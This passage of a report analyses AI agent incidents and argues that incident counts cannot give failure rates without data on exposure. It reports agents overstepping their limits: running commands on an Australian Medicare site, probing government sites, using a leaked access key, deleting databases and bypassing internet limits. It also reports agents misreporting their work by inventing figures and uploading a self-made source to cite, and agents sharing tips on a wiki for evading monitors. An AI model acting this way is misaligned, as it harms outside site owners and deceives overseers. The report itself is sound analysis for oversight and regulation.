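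Evidence published since then counts against it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI first notified the agency that runs the site. According to the email, the model could use the page where the public requests reports to send commands that the server would run without requiring a password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. Five days later, the agency confirmed that the site had a vulnerability.

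The archived code may still explain why the agent needed no password, but an ordinary visitor doesn't make a server carry out instructions, so the agent probably went beyond what the site was meant to allow. The details remain uncertain. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs by late September, and the government published its review's recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

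A health economist who could not get a table from the site would most likely have emailed the agency or used different figures. Someone with hacking skills could have done what the agent did, and people have done far worse in Australia. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier breaches that exposed the data of 9.5 million customers of the phone company Optus, 9.7 million of the health insurer Medibank and 12.9 million people who had used the prescription service MediSecure. The agent did little damage by comparison, but the list includes only famous breaches, and nobody publishes a similar list of minor intrusions by people.

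The aftermath also differed from that of a human intrusion. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, and nobody read the email until the next day. That was slow, but human intruders rarely notify their victims at all. A human intruder would, however, have risked prosecution. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is now considering an offence of failing to prevent such conduct, which would apply to the company.

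### Ordinary questions, aggressive searches

Like the Medicare agent, other agents have attacked websites while looking up statistics. Some agents had used urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses, to get around limits on their internet access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, searched the service's public records. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports three attempted break-ins in May and June 2026, at the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and an Australian health institute. In each case, the agents had first tried to get the data by normal means.

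None of the three attempts appears to have succeeded, although public records can't rule out other attempts that did. The researchers linked two of the three to agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own.

A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), found that agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June. Most of them seem to have been trying to find out which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students bullied over race. One request was a crude attempt to get past the site's filters. It failed, and the department noticed no effect on its services.

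A person making one request every five seconds would need about 278 hours to make that many. A programmer could write a script that sent them all in a day, but would be unlikely to bother for one question and would probably stop once the answer arrived. Many agents were working on the same question separately, so each may have sent a modest number of requests while the site received all of them.

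The same study found 899 requests to Canada's national archive for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, of which 13 (1.4%) were attempted attacks. This is one of the few cases where the number of attacks can be compared with a total number of requests. However, the researchers did not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI, and they chose this batch because it contained attacks.

The forensics company Asymmetric Security concluded that OpenAI's agents had taken data, most of it public, from 55 sites between March and September (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). According to Fortune (2026), AI agents also made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki that anyone can edit, using its pages to exchange tips on cheating and avoiding monitors. When the moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a workaround for the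 others. Human spammers also misuse wikis this way, and the harm was mostly the moderators' lost time.

Some cases are closer to office misconduct. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a model that was looking for earnings figures in a California county. It used an access key that someone had left exposed online, and when it still couldn't find the figures, it invented them. Another model had the right answer to a question about lakes but was instructed to cite a web page, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. An employee might well upload the file without thinking to ask, but most would be dismissed for using a stranger's key and then inventing figures.

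Nearly all of these cases involve OpenAI, which doesn't prove that its agents behave worse than others. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began an extensive review of its records, and outside researchers began looking specifically for traces of its agents. Other companies will have found fewer cases if they searched less. Not every case started inside OpenAI, which has also described evaluations by outside testers in which a misconfigured test environment let its models reach the public internet.

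### Why incident reports don't give accident rates

The Hugging Face intrusion, a single well-documented case, is enough to prove that agents can attack outside companies without being told to. But cases alone can't show how often agents or people do such things.

Suppose that in one year AI agents delete 20 live databases and human engineers delete 2,000. If newspapers report half of the agents' cases but only one in 200 of the engineers', readers will hear about ten of each and won't be able to tell from the coverage that engineers deleted 100 times as many.

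| | Deletions | Reported | Maintenance jobs | Deletions per million jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 2,000 | 10 | 100 million | 20 |
| Agents, if they do many jobs | 20 | 10 | 1 million | 20 |
| Agents, if they do few jobs | 20 | 10 | 100,000 | 200 |

The news would look the same whether agents were exactly as dangerous as engineers or ten times as dangerous.

When choosing which cases to publish, OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms and to findings that challenge assumptions about safety, so repeated cases of a familiar failure are less likely to appear than new kinds of failure. This is a sensible way to help other developers, but it makes the published cases more varied and surprising than typical failures. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's warning that its cases are not evidence of how often such behaviour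 occurs.

Some of the selection effects in which incidents become known make agents look worse than people. An agent leaves a written record of nearly everything it does, often including its reasoning, and a company can search those records months later. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review covering billions of test and training runs. No employer could review its staff's conduct so thoroughly, let alone their thoughts, so most minor human misconduct goes undetected.

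Other omissions make agents look safer than they are. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them. It knew about the German wiki case but decided not to disclose it because it did not consider it a security incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports two incidents that the company rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months later. If serious cases can go unnoticed for months at a company that keeps full records, there are probably others that nobody has found.

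The billions of runs would be a poor substitute for the missing measure of exposure, because many of them probably had solvable tasks or no way to reach an outside system. If a review of two billion runs found 1,000 serious incidents (an invented number), the overall rate would be one in two million, but the rate among agents that had both a reason to break the rules and an opportunity could be thousands of times higher. Even an accurate count of all the actions that agents take worldwide would be only a start. The same applies to people, because most employees never have both a motive to break into another company and the means to do it.

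Tests and ordinary use also differ too much for results from one to be applied to the other. ExploitGym asked agents to hack, gave many of them impossible tasks and removed the usual protections, so a rate from that test would greatly exaggerate how often a customer's agent attacks anyone. The agents that searched for health and school statistics are more worrying because their tasks were ordinary. But the Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, and the school question closely matches one from a published AI benchmark, so neither case was everyday customer use. The deletions that developers blamed on GPT-5.6 did happen in everyday use, and the comparison with people is most obvious there because engineers do the same work with the same access.

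Australia's review recommended that the government consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. That would produce a fuller list of incidents and let regulators compare companies' reports. To compare agents with people, regulators would also have to ask how many jobs each group did with access to live systems, and require companies to report unauthorised deletions by engineers on the same form as those by agents.

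## How much authority AI systems have been given

Suppose AI agents caused ten serious incidents last year, and people doing the same work cause one per million actions. A regulator would need to know how many actions the agents took to tell whether they are more dangerous than people.

| Actions by agents | Incidents | Incidents per million actions | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 10 | 10 times as many |
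| 1 billion | 10 | 0.01 | One hundredth as many |

Chance matters much less than the gap between the two exposure figures, which differ by a factor of 1,000. A system that causes ten incidents in one year could plausibly average from about 5 to 18 a year, a range of less than a factor of four.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving no estimate when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100. By that rule, a regulator who knew only that agents took between a million and a billion actions should not publish a rate.

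The regulator might still be able to tell whether agents are getting safer by comparing incidents with use. If incidents triple while use grows fivefold, incidents per use fall by 40%. But this comparison works only if people keep reporting the same share of incidents. That is doubtful for 2026, because OpenAI and outside researchers began searching that year for cases they had previously missed.

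*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents. In the records where a generative AI system acted, someone suffered real harm in 8% of cases if the system needed approval for its actions and in 54% if it was fully autonomous. Nearly all the records about systems that needed approval come from researchers who found or demonstrated a weakness without hurting anyone, while the records about autonomous systems include 33 real attacks or spontaneous failures. The two percentages therefore don't show how much autonomy increases harm. Kumar and colleagues also warn that their registry can't provide failure rates, because it has no count of the agents in use.

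### Counting the tools that agents can use

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), the largest attempt to measure what agents have access to, covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Developers publish the tools in packages called servers, and Stein found 19,388 of these, mostly on the code-sharing site GitHub.

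A language model then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's labels about 81% of the time.

| Type of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
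| Perception | Search the internet | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Work through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Most of that growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. These tools are the hardest to limit.

Stein estimated the stakes of each tool using a US survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. Each tool got the score of the occupation it supports. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception. It had unusually many action tools for high-stakes occupations, including tools that trade or transfer cryptocurrency. Other high-stakes tools manage medication, file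 taxes or navigate drones. Many do only the less consequential parts of a job. For example, the medical tools can process images but not authorise prescriptions.

The number of servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of tools grew 36-fold over the same period, so the rise in payment servers seems to be part of the overall growth.

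The scores probably understate the danger of ordinary tools, because they describe occupations rather than what a tool can do. A tool for editing files counts as medium-stakes even if it gives an agent access to a company's live systems. The agents that deleted databases needed no tools more specialized than that.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because a tool that someone installs once and uses a thousand times a day counts the same as one that is installed and never used. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and they leave out tools that run remotely or that companies keep private. He also had to count each download of a server as one use of every tool in it. If a server has nine tools for reading files and one for deleting them, its downloads count as 90% perception, even if agents mostly use it to delete. One registry did record how often people used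 the servers, and software tools made up about 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads. The downloads therefore seem to somewhat exaggerate the role of software developers.

The most important limitation of download counts is that they measure agents' access to tools but not their permission to use them, so we also need to know how often people let agents use tools without asking for approval.

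### How often people let agents act alone

The companies that sell agents have the best data on how much authority they are given. Anthropic reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, so stretches of over 45 minutes were very unusual. People can still delegate a lot of work in short stretches. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

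Experienced users let the agent run without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This suggests that some of them have stopped approving each step but still watch what the agent does.

Anthropic also used its model to classify 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because the model sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when they didn't. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

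Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, but at that rate a billion actions would include eight million such actions. Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from tests, so some of the riskiest ones may have had no consequences.

Requiring human approval does little to limit an AI agent's authority if the person isn't paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers were working on a coding task. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

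The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But if real users are equally inattentive, 86 of every 100 dangerous commands already get through, and removing the approval step would let through only about 14 more.

By June 2026, a quarter of Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. In August, Anthropic began making automatic approval the default for individual and team plans, so that software approves actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic published its figures on human reviewers to support this change, so it had a reason to emphasise how poorly the reviewers did.

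OpenAI has published similar data on Codex, its agent for coding and office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it working for 2.5 hours. An employee at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work a day, which is possible because several agents can run at once. Someone who spent an eight-hour day only supervising those agents would have less than seven minutes for each hour of agent work.

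OpenAI's staff are not typical Codex users, though. About two thirds of users outside the company never had two agents working at the same time during the week that Johnston and colleagues studied. A user may also be watching while an agent runs, so running time is not the same as unsupervised time.

Outside users give Codex some large jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May, 25.6% of individual users had made at least one request that a language model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The share of requests that are this large could be far smaller.

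### What surveys of organisations measure

The most widely quoted figures on agents that exceed their authority have the same problem. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, and that 47% had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The alliance, an industry body, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals online in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

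In Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), the 53% said that agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes", which is milder than the headline, and 8% said it never happens. The alliance's example of a violation is an agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one to ask for a quote. This exceeds the agent's authority but may do no harm.

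Neither 53% nor 47% is a failure rate per action. If an organisation's agents take *n* actions a year, and each has an independent probability *p* of exceeding its permissions, then

probability of at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)^n

We can set this equal to 0.53 and solve for *p*. The answer depends almost entirely on *n*:

| Agent actions per organisation each year | Violation rate that would produce 53% |
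|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 130,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 13 million |

None of these rates is an estimate, because real organisations differ in size and their agents' violations are not independent. But according to the formula, the percentage will rise as organisations use agents more, even if each action becomes somewhat safer.

Other surveys gave different numbers. A second one from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), published five days later, found that 65% of respondents had experienced incidents related to AI agents in the past year. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence, another security company. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the organisations, but only 29% reported a measurable effect. The 29% figure is probably the most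 useful of these for judging harm, although it too counts organisations rather than actions.

None of these surveys provides a matching figure for human staff. Nearly all large employers would probably have to say that at least one employee had exceeded their permissions in the past year. It might then be accurate to say that agents break the rules at fewer organisations than people do, but that comparison would be just as uninformative as the surveys' figures for agents.

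Official statistics on AI use don't measure how much authority companies give AI systems. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census Bureau figures showing that AI use among companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% by August. The figures count a company that uses only a chatbot the same as one that lets an agent pay its suppliers.

### Which actions people want to permit

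The authority agents have also depends on what people think agents should be allowed to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and then surveyed software practitioners about the permissions they give agents. The practitioners' decisions depended on the risk, the task, the scope of the permission and where the agent was working. They also cared about whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it and whether they could find out later what had happened. But time pressure and fatigue affected how closely they monitored agents, which fits the poor results of Anthropic's testers.

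The respondents work with software, where they can often restore an earlier version. Their answers are little evidence of whether patients would let an agent change their medication, or whether the public would accept an agent deciding who gets a loan.

Saeri and colleagues draw on a study in which 272 AI risk experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. The experts considered information, finance and insurance, and national security the most vulnerable sectors. In Stein's data, agents appear to be gaining access to tools fastest in software and finance, so two of the sectors that worry experts most are also among the first to hand over authority. However, the experts were judging the risks of AI in general, and someone could think finance very vulnerable to AI-assisted fraud and still want agents to make routine payments.

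### What a regulator would need to know

Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harm to count and over what period. For example: of all maintenance jobs with permission to change a live database, how many each year end in an unauthorised deletion? A regulator could ask this about people and agents separately, and would need the following data on both:

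- The number of jobs each group did. Jobs are a better unit than actions, because an agent may take 200 small steps to do what an engineer does with three commands, which would make its error rate per action look misleadingly low.
- The access and safeguards they had, including whether someone else had to approve changes.
- The difficulty of the jobs, in case managers give agents only the easy ones.
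- Every unauthorised deletion, including those that someone reversed at once, with the cost in money or hours of outage.
- How each deletion came to light. Agents leave fuller records than people, so the regulator should also have a random sample of both groups' jobs checked equally thoroughly.
- The model and version behind each agent, to identify faults that affect many companies at once.

Without such data, researchers have to use substitutes for exposure, and some are much better than others. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven for driverless cars, which directly measure the cars' activity. For deepfakes, it uses the number of GitHub users who have starred the software that makes them, which is a poor measure of how many deepfakes have been made. Downloads of agent tools are a better measure of activity than GitHub stars, but a worse one than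 miles driven.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) describes a survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell their agents' actions from their staff's. A sensible first requirement would be for every agent to have its own account instead of using an employee's.
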